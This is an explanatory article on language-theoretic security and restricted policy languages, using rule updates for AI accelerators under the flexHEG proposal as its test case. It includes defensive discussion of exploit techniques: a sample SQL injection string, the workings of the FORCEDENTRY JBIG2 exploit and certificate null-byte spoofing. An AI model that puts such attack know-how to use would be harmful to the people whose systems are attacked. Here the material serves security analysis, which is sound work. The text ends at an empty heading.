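# Language-theoretic security and policy languages that are deliberately not Turing-complete, with AI chip rules as the test case

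## Updatable rules on AI chips and the theory needed to judge them

Rules for AI chips are a hard test of both language-theoretic security and deliberately limited policy languages. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is an approach to computer security that treats every input to a program as a sentence in a formal language. Its central claim is that programmers can secure a program only if its valid inputs form a language simple enough for the program to recognize completely before acting on them. A policy language is a notation for rules that a machine applies, such as who may open a file. The designers of some policy languages deliberately left out features of ordinary programming languages, especially unrestricted loops, so that people can prove properties of the rules before relying on them.

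An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations behind AI models. Several researchers have proposed accelerators that enforce rules about their own use, such as a cap on the computation that goes into one model or a ban on running without a valid licence. Nobody knows which rules governments will want in five years, so the proposals let authorized parties send new ones to chips already in data centres. An update of this kind is an input that can be hard to classify as data or as a program. A new value for the cap is data, since existing code only compares it with another number, but a new way of deciding what counts as one training run is closer to a program, because the chip has to carry out steps that its makers never wrote. Many updates would mix the two, and whoever approves one needs to know what the chip will do with it in every situation, including those nobody has thought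 of.

### The flexHEG proposal

One detailed design for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with an auxiliary processor called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read the instructions and data that go in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done. An owner could use it solely to prove facts to others, such as that a model took less than some amount of computation to train. In a stricter configuration, it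 also blocks operations that break its rules.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour building the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the wider data centre network, because a component there has direct access to the traffic and other manufacturers can supply a replacement. Ideally, the processor would have enough computing power to double-check the work of one of the 192 parallel calculating units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The enclosure could make tampering evident to inspectors, or it could respond to an intrusion by permanently disabling the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. They think state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

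Their table of 25 design goals begins with the ability to "execute general-purpose logic". They want this for flexibility, since a processor that can run any program can check any guarantee that somebody later manages to write as a program. They also require that the system contain no backdoors for surveillance or control, and that third parties can verify its integrity. The first goal makes these requirements harder to meet, because auditors can study one fixed program at length but have to repeat their work with every update to a device that accepts arbitrary new programs. A restricted rule language is the alternative, but it would give up some of the flexibility.

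Updates arrive as firmware, the low-level code that the guarantee processor runs. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for the approval check. The device computes a hash of the new file (a short fingerprint that in practice differs for any two files), discards signatures from unknown or repeated signers, and verifies the rest against stored public keys. It accepts the file once it has counted *k* valid signatures from the *n* authorized parties. With *n* = 7 and *k* = 5, any five parties can change the rules and any three can block a change. Petrie and Aarne also suggest different thresholds for different changes, perhaps a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to change a parameter file within a specified range of values.

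The parameter file is already a very small policy language. The device can reject any value outside the range, and the signers can see from the range what the worst permitted change would be. The firmware check sets no such limit on what an update can do. It establishes only who approved the file, so it would pass an update that shuts down every chip if the file had five valid signatures.

For international use, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, start from a stricter rule: every member of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must sign each rule change. They treat *k* of *n* voting as the main alternative, but worry that approvers with a controlling share of votes could, for instance, throttle the type of chip that one particular state uses. Each update would carry an expiry date, perhaps three months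 away. After that the device locks down, unless the owner installs a newer update or some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extends the old one. Expiry makes updates compulsory, since an owner could otherwise leave the old rules in place. It also means the approvers sometimes have to judge new firmware against a deadline.

In Dalrymple's original idea, the ruleset would also limit future rulesets, so that no later update could, say, force chips to report to a government. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions most likely cannot do this. Someone would first have to define a formal language for rules, then use it to define terms such as "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home". An underlying layer of firmware that nobody can update would have to enforce the limits, so it would have to be right the first time. The language would have to be general enough to express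 useful rules and simple enough for people to reason about. Petrie and colleagues think this may become possible but do not propose a language.

### What exists in late 2026

A complete flexHEG device is still a proposal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures and chiplets that monitor memory traffic among "proposed solutions". But in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported working on a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

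Several neighbouring technologies have moved faster. One is confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts data in use and produces signed evidence of the software it is running. Petrie and Aarne recommended it as the starting point for early work. In 2025 they described Nvidia's version as an early-access release confined to a single server. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced at the CES trade show in 2026, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them.

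Location checks have reached customers too. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described the software before its release, when Nvidia planned to make it an optional update. It runs on the customer's machines and estimates a chip's rough location from the communication delay to Nvidia-run servers. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will now require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to deploy its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of hardware and covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs.

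The closest thing to an updatable policy is the Weight Custody Manifest, a developer preview from the company OPAQUE, described in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). A model's builder signs a set of conditions, and a key broker (a server that holds the decryption key) releases the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100. The public test suite of 91 checks is weaker evidence, since it uses synthetic certificates and skips cryptographic verification of the GPU. The conditions also determine only whether to release the key, and the broker makes that decision rather than a processor inside the accelerator's enclosure.

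Physical protection lags behind. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a sensor die bonded to the back of a processor, which stops the chip from booting if somebody tampers with it or removes it. AMD plans it for a family of adaptive chips aimed at defence, networking and similar markets, with samples due in the second half of 2027, but cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The flexHEG proposal suggests Caliptra, an open-source design for the circuit that gives a chip its identity and a trusted start-up, as a possible base for the guarantee processor. PUFsecurity (2026), a vendor with a commercial interest, claims that its component is already part of Caliptra products from a maker of server management chips.

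None of these products, as the sources describe them, has an evaluator on the accelerator that accepts general rules from several parties who distrust one another. Much of the missing work is software. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a language for describing workloads, with its checking system, would take about 20 person-years, and automatic checking of basic guarantees another four. They wanted deployment by 2027, but they estimate that new chips with the mechanism built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, that would have happened around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest. Retrofitted parts could come sooner.

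### Three inputs with three authors

A simple rule might allow a training run to exceed 10²⁶ operations only if the operator holds an unexpired licence. To apply this rule, the device needs three kinds of input, which come from different people.

A policy is a machine-readable set of rules that authorized parties load onto the device. Trusted code called the policy evaluator applies the policy to a request and returns a decision. States, regulators or the owner write policies and replace them every few months or years. Before any request arrives, they need to know a policy's meaning, which is the set of requests it would allow.

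Facts are the data the evaluator uses to reach its decision. Here they would include the current time, the licence's expiry date and the number of operations so far. The device's own clock and counters supply some facts, and outside authorities sign others, such as the licence. Facts are easy to read because they are usually short and have a fixed format. Making sure they are true is harder. If a counter misses half the operations, even a perfectly written cap on operations will allow twice as many as intended.

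The remaining input is the workload description, a developer's declaration of the computation that the accelerator will run or has run. For example, one line might record that device 12 multiplied two matrices of a given size and sent the result to device 17. The rule needs this because a counter on one chip cannot show which operations belong to the same training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that workload descriptions amount to 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for a cluster of 100,000. The developer may be the person the rule is supposed to restrain, so the guarantee processor has to check the claims, for instance by recomputing random samples of the results.

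In the flexHEG reports, the policy and the evaluator are typically in one firmware file. Separating them lets a designer restrict the language policies are written in while still allowing the accelerator to run any program. The restriction then constrains the people who write rules, and developers need not notice it.

### Languages, grammars and the machines that recognize them

A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. Valid licence numbers form one, provided the issuer has settled exactly which strings count. A grammar is a finite list of rewriting rules that produces every string in the language and no others. Suppose a licence number is the letter L followed by one or more digits. Two rules are enough:

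- *Licence* → L *Digits*
- *Digits* → *digit* or *digit* *Digits*

Rewriting *Licence* step by step gives L *Digits*, then L4 *Digits*, then L40 *Digits*, then L407. No sequence of steps gives 4L07. A recognizer for this language is code that accepts every string the grammar can produce and rejects all others.

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four levels by the form of their rules. Each level corresponds to a type of automaton, an idealized machine with a certain kind of memory. A language at one level also belongs to every level below it in this table.

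| Level | Machine that recognizes it | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton: a fixed number of states and no other memory | Licence numbers such as L407 |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton: adds a stack, which gives back the last item stored first | Conditions with correctly nested brackets, to any depth |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton: a read-write tape whose length is proportional to the input | A list of device names followed by the same list in the same order |
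| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine: an unlimited read-write tape | The texts of all programs that eventually stop |

To match brackets, a machine must keep track of how many are open, and a finite automaton with 50 states can't do this if the nesting goes deep enough. A pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack. But a stack returns items in reverse order, so a pushdown automaton can compare a list with its mirror image but not, in general, with an exact copy. The Turing machine in the bottom row has unlimited memory and can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but for some programs that never stop, it will run forever without giving an answer.

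A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether a finite automaton accepts the string L407 is decidable, since the automaton finishes reading it in four steps. Whether two finite automata accept exactly the same strings is also decidable, but the same question about two context-free grammars is undecidable in general. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs who do not trust each other's hardware might each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, with the device locking down if the outputs differ. Whether two such processors would accept the same policy files is an equivalence question, and a simpler file format gives a better chance of answering it before deployment.

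### What no checker can decide

A language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation that a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory could carry out. Whole-number variables of any size, instructions to add or subtract one, and a loop that repeats while a variable is not zero are enough. If the language instead fixes the number of repetitions before each loop starts, every program stops, but some computations become impossible to write.

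The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No algorithm answers it for all programs, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a checker H always answered correctly, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D would loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it therefore loops if H's answer is that D stops, and stops if H's answer is that D loops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

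A policy author can run into this by accident. For example, a rule might start with a licence number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, repeat until it reaches 1, and then allow the request. Every number tried so far reaches 1, but nobody has proved that all numbers do. A real chip has finite memory, so in principle one could list all its states and look for a repetition, but a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is too many to list.

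Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from stopping to behaviour in general. It covers any property of what programs compute, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide whether each program in a Turing-complete language has such a property. For example, no checker can decide for every firmware update whether it would ever "phone home" by sending data to an outside authority. Given any program that sends nothing, one could build an update that runs the program and then sends the chip's location to a ministry. That update phones home if and only if the program stops, so a checker that could decide this would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If future rules are general-purpose firmware, no fixed layer underneath can correctly sort all possible updates into those that phone home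 and those that do not.

The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. Davidad, in *flexHEG*, cites HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, as having shown in the 2010s that engineers can produce software with no exploitable bugs in the software domain. A checker can also reject every update that it fails to prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones. Both approaches have drawbacks in a system with regular updates. A proof covers only one version of the code, so each general-purpose update needs a new proof, possibly while a security hole is open and the old rules are about to expire.

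Petrie and Aarne raise the halting problem and Rice's theorem when discussing workload descriptions, but they are unsure how much these limits matter there. They argue that if the device records the operations the accelerator performed, nobody has to predict which branch a program will take. That seems right for a record of past operations, but it does not carry over to policies, because approvers have to judge before a policy runs how it will handle requests that nobody has made yet.

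### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the rule that a chip runs only with an unexpired licence, it includes the clock, the code that verifies the licence's signature, the memory that stores the authority's public key, the policy evaluator and the enclosure. An owner who can set the clock back a year can keep using an expired licence even if everything else works correctly. What the base includes depends on the rule. If a compute cap relies on the accelerator's own performance counters, the base includes those counters. A guarantee processor on the data path can treat much of the accelerator as a black box, which is one reason Petrie and Aarne like placing it there.

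Whether policies arrive as firmware or as data also affects the trusted computing base. If each new policy is firmware, every rule change replaces part of that base, and a mistake in a licensing rule could also disable the signature check. If the evaluator instead stays fixed and interprets policies as data, a bad policy can still produce bad decisions, but it has no instruction for rewriting the code that checks signatures, keeps time or installs the next policy. This protection holds only if the evaluator handles every policy file correctly, including files an attacker has designed to trigger errors.

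## The LangSec argument and its premises

LangSec is a theory of when programmers can write an evaluator that withstands hostile files. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) consider an input language that is simple to parse a precondition for security, and they expect it to improve security greatly. Parsing an input means working out its structure from the raw bytes, such as where one field ends and the next begins.

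The argument has five premises:

1. An exploit is unexpected computation that an attacker causes by sending crafted input.
2. The code that handles input acts as a recognizer, whether or not its programmers designed it as one.
3. If no algorithm can decide which inputs are valid, no recognizer for them can be correct.
4. Any computing power that an input language offers beyond what the task needs is a privilege granted to the attacker.
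5. Programs that exchange data must parse it alike, and no general algorithm can check that two grammars agree once they go beyond the deterministic context-free languages, which a pushdown automaton can recognize without ever guessing between alternatives.

If nobody can check undecidable inputs, and surplus computational power helps attackers, then designers should make the input language and its parser only as powerful as the task requires. Sassaman and colleagues call this first principle the Minimal Computational Power Principle, or "Starve the Turing Beast". The second principle is that if components have to parse messages alike, those messages should belong to a language simple enough that someone can verify that the parsers agree. The article supports its argument with examples rather than measurements, and some of the premises are stronger than others.

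### Exploits as programs

A buffer overflow shows how input can turn into computation. A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory. If a program copies an input into it without checking the length, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. The sender can then choose what the processor does, often by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contains. Sassaman and colleagues call this collection of bugs and borrowed features a weird machine, with the crafted input as its program.

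Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), gave the term a formal definition. He starts from the machine that the programmer meant to build, which has a finite set of states and rules for moving between them. The program imitates this intended machine on a real processor, whose memory can take far more configurations than the intended machine has states. Dullien sorts the configurations into three sets that do not overlap:

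*Q*(cpu) = *Q*(sane) ∪ *Q*(transitory) ∪ *Q*(weird)

A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs on the way from one sane state to another and leads to the next sane state whatever input arrives. For example, a program is in a transitory state when it has stored a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. All other states are weird. In a weird state the code keeps running, but the data no longer have the meaning the code relies on. The weird machine is this code running on weird states, with the attacker's inputs as its instructions. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property of the intended machine.

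Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of 32-bit numbers, each made up of a password and a secret. Anyone who submits a password receives the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess. Dullien wrote the server twice, once with the pairs in a plain array and once with linked lists, in which each entry also holds the address of the next one. He allowed the attacker to flip a single bit of memory, at any time and anywhere outside the processor's registers.

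With linked lists, a single bit flip can let the attacker obtain the victim's secret. The flip shifts a pointer by one cell, so the server treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker submits that secret, the server frees three cells that span two entries and overwrites the victim's password with a memory address the attacker can predict. The attacker then submits that address as a password and receives the victim's secret. For the array version, Dullien proves that a bit flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary requests would, when there are about four billion possible passwords.

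Both versions accept exactly the same inputs, pairs of fixed-length numbers, which are about as simple as an input language can be. Only one version is exploitable under this fault, so the input language alone does not determine how secure a program is. Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but Dullien also lists hardware faults. Those matter for a guarantee processor because its owner physically possesses it and may want it to fail.

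A formal proof helps only where its assumptions hold. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, examined systems in which an untrusted program comes with a proof of its own safety, and found that weird machines can still arise when the proof doesn't cover everything that must be ruled out. An approver who relied on proofs about new firmware would face the same problem.

Dullien criticizes the LangSec literature for using "weird machine" vaguely and with slightly different meanings. LangSec researchers do not seem to have contested his version of the idea. *What are Weird Machines?*, a page on Dartmouth College's computer science website, calls his paper the most notable recent development in formalizing it. Sassaman and colleagues conceded in 2011 that a provably correct parser would greatly reduce the reachable attack surface but would not make a system unexploitable.

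### Input handling as recognition

Every parser is a recognizer, since it accepts some byte strings and rejects others. Sassaman and colleagues object that most programmers write their recognizers by hand, so the strings a program accepts differ from those in the documented format in ways nobody has described. The checks also tend to be scattered throughout the program. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) warn in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* that any statement that touches input may be parsing it. The LangSec remedy is to write a grammar, generate the recognizer from it, and let the recognizer finish before any other code acts on the input.

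In the technical report *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), Sassaman and colleagues separate three properties of a parser. A sound parser accepts nothing outside its language, a complete one accepts everything in it, and a terminating one always stops. Soundness and termination matter most for keeping attackers out. A parser that is sound but incomplete rejects some legitimate inputs, which may inconvenience users or even cause an outage but does not let attackers in.

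The premise that input handling is recognition seems right, but part of what makes an input valid may lie outside its bytes. Sassaman and colleagues themselves require a network message both to fit the grammar and to be legal given the messages that came before it. On an AI chip, a well-formed licence may have expired, or an owner may try to reinstall an older, more permissive policy whose signatures are genuine. A recognizer for the file format cannot detect either problem, because detecting them also requires facts such as the current time and the version number of the latest policy.

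### Undecidable validity

SQL, which programs use to query databases, is the article's main example of a language that became too expressive for its checkers. According to Sassaman and colleagues, SQL was context-free until a feature called WITH RECURSIVE made it Turing-complete, and Turing completeness "makes validation hopeless".

That conflates two questions. Whether a text is a well-formed SQL query is a question of syntax, which databases check for every query they receive. According to the technical report, PostgreSQL, SQLite and MySQL all use LR grammars, a type that describes deterministic context-free languages. The undecidable questions are about what a query does, such as whether it ever finishes. Similarly, in most programming languages, a compiler can always reject a program with a missing bracket, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

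The premise is therefore true, but it applies only where "valid" refers to behaviour. A policy evaluator for a Turing-complete language could have a perfect recognizer for policy files, but the approvers would still have no general method for working out what a well-formed policy will decide. For policies, the difficulty is mainly in approving them, and much less in parsing them.

Even where validity is undecidable, a recognizer can be safe if it refuses some valid inputs. The LangSec authors' own remedy for SQL injection works this way. Suppose a website builds a login query by pasting a visitor's name and password into a template:

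`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...' AND password = '...'`

A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the password box changes the structure of the login query. The quotation mark after x ends the password early, and the rest becomes a condition that is always true, so the database returns every user. Dejector, a tool from 2005, starts with a list of the queries the application is supposed to send and keeps only the rules of the database's grammar that those queries need. The remaining grammar allows any name and password in the login query but has no rule for OR in that position, so a recognizer built from it rejects the attack. It would also reject a harmless new query that was not on the list.

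The Chomsky hierarchy was of practical use here. Several rival tools approximated the acceptable queries with a finite automaton, and one tool's developers argued that nested structures did not arise in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in PostgreSQL's grammar where nesting occurs. An attacker could therefore use deeply nested queries, which the tool and the database may interpret differently.

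Undecidability explains few of the holes that attackers use, however. In 2006 Daniel Bleichenbacher presented a way to forge digital signatures that worked on programs that failed to check the padding, a run of filler bytes with a prescribed form. The technical report gives a simple procedure that decides whether the padding is right. In the slides *Secure input handling* (2022), Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, lists more recent examples, which are memory errors in software that reads playlists, project files and packets sent to a drone. He attributes such bugs to the number of input formats, their complexity or poor specification, and handwritten parsers, often in unsafe languages such as C, and does not list undecidability as a cause.

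Strictly, hardly anything about a real device is undecidable, since its memory is finite and Dullien can model any real program as a finite-state machine. The Chomsky levels are therefore a guide to how hard a problem is, not to whether it can be solved, and they can be a poor guide. Sassaman and colleagues class any format with a length field as at least context-sensitive, because the value of one part determines the structure of another. *The Postel Principle Patch*, a short statement of LangSec advice, accordingly tells designers to avoid length fields. But a one-byte length has only 256 possible values, so a finite automaton with a few hundred states can check it, and an ordinary program needs only a counter. Length fields are dangerous mostly because programmers trust the number without comparing it with the space available.

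### Flaws that a correct parser does not stop

In the login attack, the database parses the query correctly and executes it as written. *LangSec revisited* (Poll, 2018) uses cases like this to divide input flaws into two kinds. A processing flaw is a bug in the code that handles an input, such as a buffer overflow in a PDF viewer. A forwarding flaw occurs when a program passes an input to another system, which interprets it in a way that nobody intended. An attacker who exploits a forwarding flaw uses a feature that somebody built on purpose but exposed by mistake.

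Malicious email attachments can exploit either processing flaws or forwarding flaws. A crafted PDF that overflows a buffer exploits a processing flaw, which is a specific bug in a specific viewer. A Word document with a hostile macro exploits a forwarding flaw, and it works when Word behaves as designed and the recipient is persuaded to enable macros. Attackers often find the macro easier. Poll says that nearly all the work at the annual LangSec workshop has dealt with processing flaws, and points out that forwarding flaws could remain even if programmers eliminated every parser bug.

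Cleaning up the input on arrival does not work well either, because it may not yet be clear where the text will be used. A quotation mark that is harmless in a web page can be dangerous in a database query. The web programming language PHP once had a setting that automatically added backslashes to all incoming data, but its developers removed it in 2012. Poll recommends parameterized queries, in which the program sends the query's structure and the visitor's text separately, so that the text cannot change the structure. He also recommends different data types for different kinds of text. A compiler can then reject a program that puts a visitor's raw text where a web page requires trusted HTML.

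The LangSec researchers had at least part of an answer before Poll wrote. Their technical report treats injection as a language problem, because the attacker's query is valid for the database in isolation but invalid for the database's role in the application. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) traces input-handling bugs to checks too weak to establish what a program assumes about its input and to components that interpret the same input differently. Poll replies that the paper's catalogue leaves out many of the habits that cause forwarding flaws, along with the remedies.

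The two positions are compatible. A program can run a recognizer on the text it is about to send, as Dejector does, but its designers first have to know which language each piece of text will end up in. On an AI chip, they have to know this even for text that looks inert. A guarantee processor might copy a licence holder's name from a signed file into a log, and management software elsewhere in the data centre might then read the log. Poll's 2021 slides class Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a popular logging library, as a forwarding flaw. The library treated certain text in log messages as an instruction to look something up on another server.

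### Computing power as privilege

Security engineers have long tried to give each program only the permissions it needs. Sassaman and colleagues extend this rule to computation, so that adding loops to an input format would count as granting a permission and would need a corresponding risk assessment. PDF files offer some support for this view. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security research team Project Zero, recall that JavaScript inside PDFs once made reliable exploits far easier to develop.

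FORCEDENTRY, the exploit Beer and Groß examine, is a harder case because it involves an image format with no scripting. The Israeli company NSO Group developed it, and it was used against the iPhone of a Saudi activist. It arrived as an iMessage attachment and needed no click. The attachment had a GIF extension but was a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, a format from the late 1990s for compressing black-and-white scans. A JBIG2 file is a series of drawing commands that the decoder carries out in a single pass. To restore fine detail, a command can combine a stored shape with the pixels already on the page using a logical operation such as AND or XOR.

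The decoder added up the sizes of several items in a 32-bit number, and a crafted file could make the total exceed the maximum and wrap around to near zero. The decoder then reserved too little memory, and the attackers used the resulting memory corruption to remove the limits on the page. Drawing commands could then combine bits elsewhere in memory as if they were pixels, using AND and XOR, which are enough to build any logic circuit. With more than 70,000 commands, the attackers built a small computer, including registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it. Apple fixed the bug in September 2021.

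LangSec explains the cause well, since the decoder accepted a file it could not handle, and a recognizer that checked the total first would have refused it. But nothing about this was undecidable, and the absence of loops did not protect the phone. Beer and Groß describe the result as computationally equivalent to JavaScript. Strictly, a fixed list of operations that runs once can compute any function of a fixed number of bits but cannot repeat a step indefinitely, which the attackers evidently did not need to do.

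The idea of power as privilege therefore makes more sense for individual operations than for levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. The same bug would probably have been harder to exploit in a format without logical operations between image regions, though it might still have been exploitable. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) covers a later attack through another image format, WebP. The analyst first guessed that NSO had again built a weird machine out of the format's own features, but this "turned out to be completely wrong".

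A small policy language for AI chips limits what a policy can do only while its evaluator works correctly. If the language has comparisons and addition but no loops, a policy can do nothing beyond those operations. But if the evaluator has a memory bug, an attacker may be able to use the same operations on the rest of the trusted computing base. Sassaman and colleagues suggested using reprogrammable circuits that give a parser only a finite automaton or a pushdown automaton, so that a bug leaves an attacker with less computing power to exploit. The flexHEG design goal of executing general-purpose logic requires more capable hardware, although a device could in principle combine a weak circuit for reading policies with a strong processor for checking workloads.

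### Two readings of one message

A parser differential occurs when two programs read different meanings from the same bytes. The best-known LangSec example concerns X.509 certificates, the files browsers use to verify a website's identity. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name, then signs a certificate that ties the name to the applicant's cryptographic key.

Suppose an applicant who owns badguy.com requests a certificate for the name "www.paypal.com", followed by a zero byte and then ".badguy.com". The certificate authority's software stores each string with its length, so it reads the whole name, finds that it belongs to badguy.com and signs the certificate. Some browsers stored strings as the C programming language does, with a zero byte marking the end, so they read only "www.paypal.com" and accepted the attacker's certificate as PayPal's.

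Dan Kaminsky, Patterson and Sassaman found this and other cases by comparing how different programs parsed the same certificates. One certificate listed four names in a row: the attacker's site, two banks and an asterisk, which stands for any name. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. Moxie Marlinspike independently discovered the zero-byte problem. Sassaman and colleagues argue that such bugs look random when found one at a time, but that comparing parsers systematically shows their common cause.

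The evidence that programs must parse alike is strong, but the undecidability result is less relevant to it than the article suggests. The theorem concerns whether two grammars accept the same set of strings. In the PayPal case, the certificate authority and the browser both accepted the certificate but read different names in it, so proving that they accepted the same files would not have revealed the problem. They needed to interpret each file the same way, which is a stronger condition. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every pair of grammars, so someone may still be able to prove that two particular parsers agree.

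Designers can sometimes avoid the question by using one parser in both places. Dejector reuses PostgreSQL's grammar, which ties it to a particular version of the database. Where the parsers have to differ, a simpler format helps. For deterministic context-free languages, an algorithm can decide whether two grammars are equivalent, but not whether one accepts everything the other does. For regular languages, it can decide both. The second question would matter to approvers who want to know whether a new evaluator still accepts every policy file the old one did.

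A guarantee processor may face parser differentials in two ways. If two rival blocs each supply a processor, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, a policy file that the two read differently would lock the device down. That is safer than silently applying the wrong rule, but it gives anyone who can get such a file approved a way to cause an outage. A guarantee processor also watches traffic on its way to an accelerator, much as an intrusion detection system watches traffic on its way to a server. Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed in 1998 that attackers could craft traffic that the detection system reassembled into one message and the server into another. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a monitor is reliable only if it interprets traffic exactly as its target does.

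Their case against Postel's law rests on the same problem. In the TCP specification, Jon Postel, one of the designers of the early internet, advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". A program that follows this advice tries to interpret a slightly malformed message. Each programmer has to guess what the sender meant, and different guesses produce parser differentials. The errors also spread, because other programs have to accommodate them. For example, several web servers implemented an encryption protocol incorrectly to work with Internet Explorer.

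*The Postel Principle Patch* replaces the second half of Postel's law with "Be definite about what you accept". In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) blame misinterpretations of the principle for the spread of insecurity, but they also credit it with a fundamental role in the internet's development. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, looks for a middle ground and recalls that Postel wanted independently written programs to be able to work together at all.

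Interoperability matters less for a policy file than for an email or a web page, because a few approvers control the format and can agree on it in advance. Strictness still causes problems when the format changes. If the approvers added a field to next year's policy, an older chip that rejects every file with an unfamiliar field would reject that policy. If policies expire, the chip would then lock down unless the approvers had extended the old policy or updated the chip's recognizer in time.

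## Strict recognizers for policy files

To apply the LangSec remedy to policy files, the designers of a guarantee processor would build a parser from a grammar. The parser would accept or reject each file as a whole, and the policy evaluator would receive typed values instead of the original bytes. A six-line file is enough to illustrate these steps and where they can go wrong.

### From a grammar to a typed object

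Suppose a policy contains a version number, a cap on the operations in one training run, and the public keys of the parties who may sign the next update. The cap is in units of 10²⁰ operations, so 1,000,000 means 10²⁶. The keys in this example have four hexadecimal digits, but real ones often have 64.

```
version=7
limit=1000000
key=3fa2
key=81c0
key=d95e
end
```

In the grammar, ↵ is the end of a line and a vertical bar separates alternatives:

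- *Policy* → `version=` *Number* ↵ `limit=` *Number* ↵ *Keys* `end` ↵
- *Keys* → between one and seven of *Key*
- *Key* → `key=` *Hex* *Hex* *Hex* *Hex* ↵
- *Number* → `0` | *Nonzero* followed by at most 17 of *Digit*
- *Nonzero* → `1` | `2` | … | `9`
- *Digit* → `0` | *Nonzero*
- *Hex* → *Digit* | `a` | `b` | … | `f`

Momot and colleagues advise designers to define the meaning, content, length and place of every field. This grammar defines all of these except meaning, so a separate document has to state the unit of the limit.

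Even a well-organized handwritten parser can be hard to audit. The web server Nginx had one, a finite automaton with 57 branching statements and 272 single-character cases in 2,300 lines of code. Momot and colleagues report that nobody discovered an integer overflow in it for over ten years, although engineers had understood a very similar bug in the Apache web server since 2002. They recommend using a parser generator, which writes the code from the grammar, or a library such as Hammer, which lets programmers combine small parsing functions into code with the same structure as the grammar.

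A stronger option is to prove that the parser matches the grammar. *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars* (2020) extends such a proof to failed parses as well as successful ones. Failed parses matter for policy files because a parser that wrongly rejects an urgent update also causes harm.

The finished parser reads to the end of the file before it returns anything. If it finds a leading zero, a missing `end` or a stray byte after the last line, it rejects the whole file without trying to repair it. Otherwise, if it accepts the file, it returns an object with two 64-bit integers and a list of one to seven keys. Only the parser can create objects of this type, and the evaluator takes no other input, so code that passes it raw bytes does not compile.

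Some checks are hard to express in a grammar. For example, the keys should all differ, but an automaton that compared each full-length key with the previous one would need a state for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. A few lines of ordinary code can do the comparison. *Seventy Years of Parsing* (Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith, 2026) describes the same problem with checksums, which programs usually verify after parsing. The recognizer can run such checks on the parsed values and release the object only if they succeed.

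### One file for each policy

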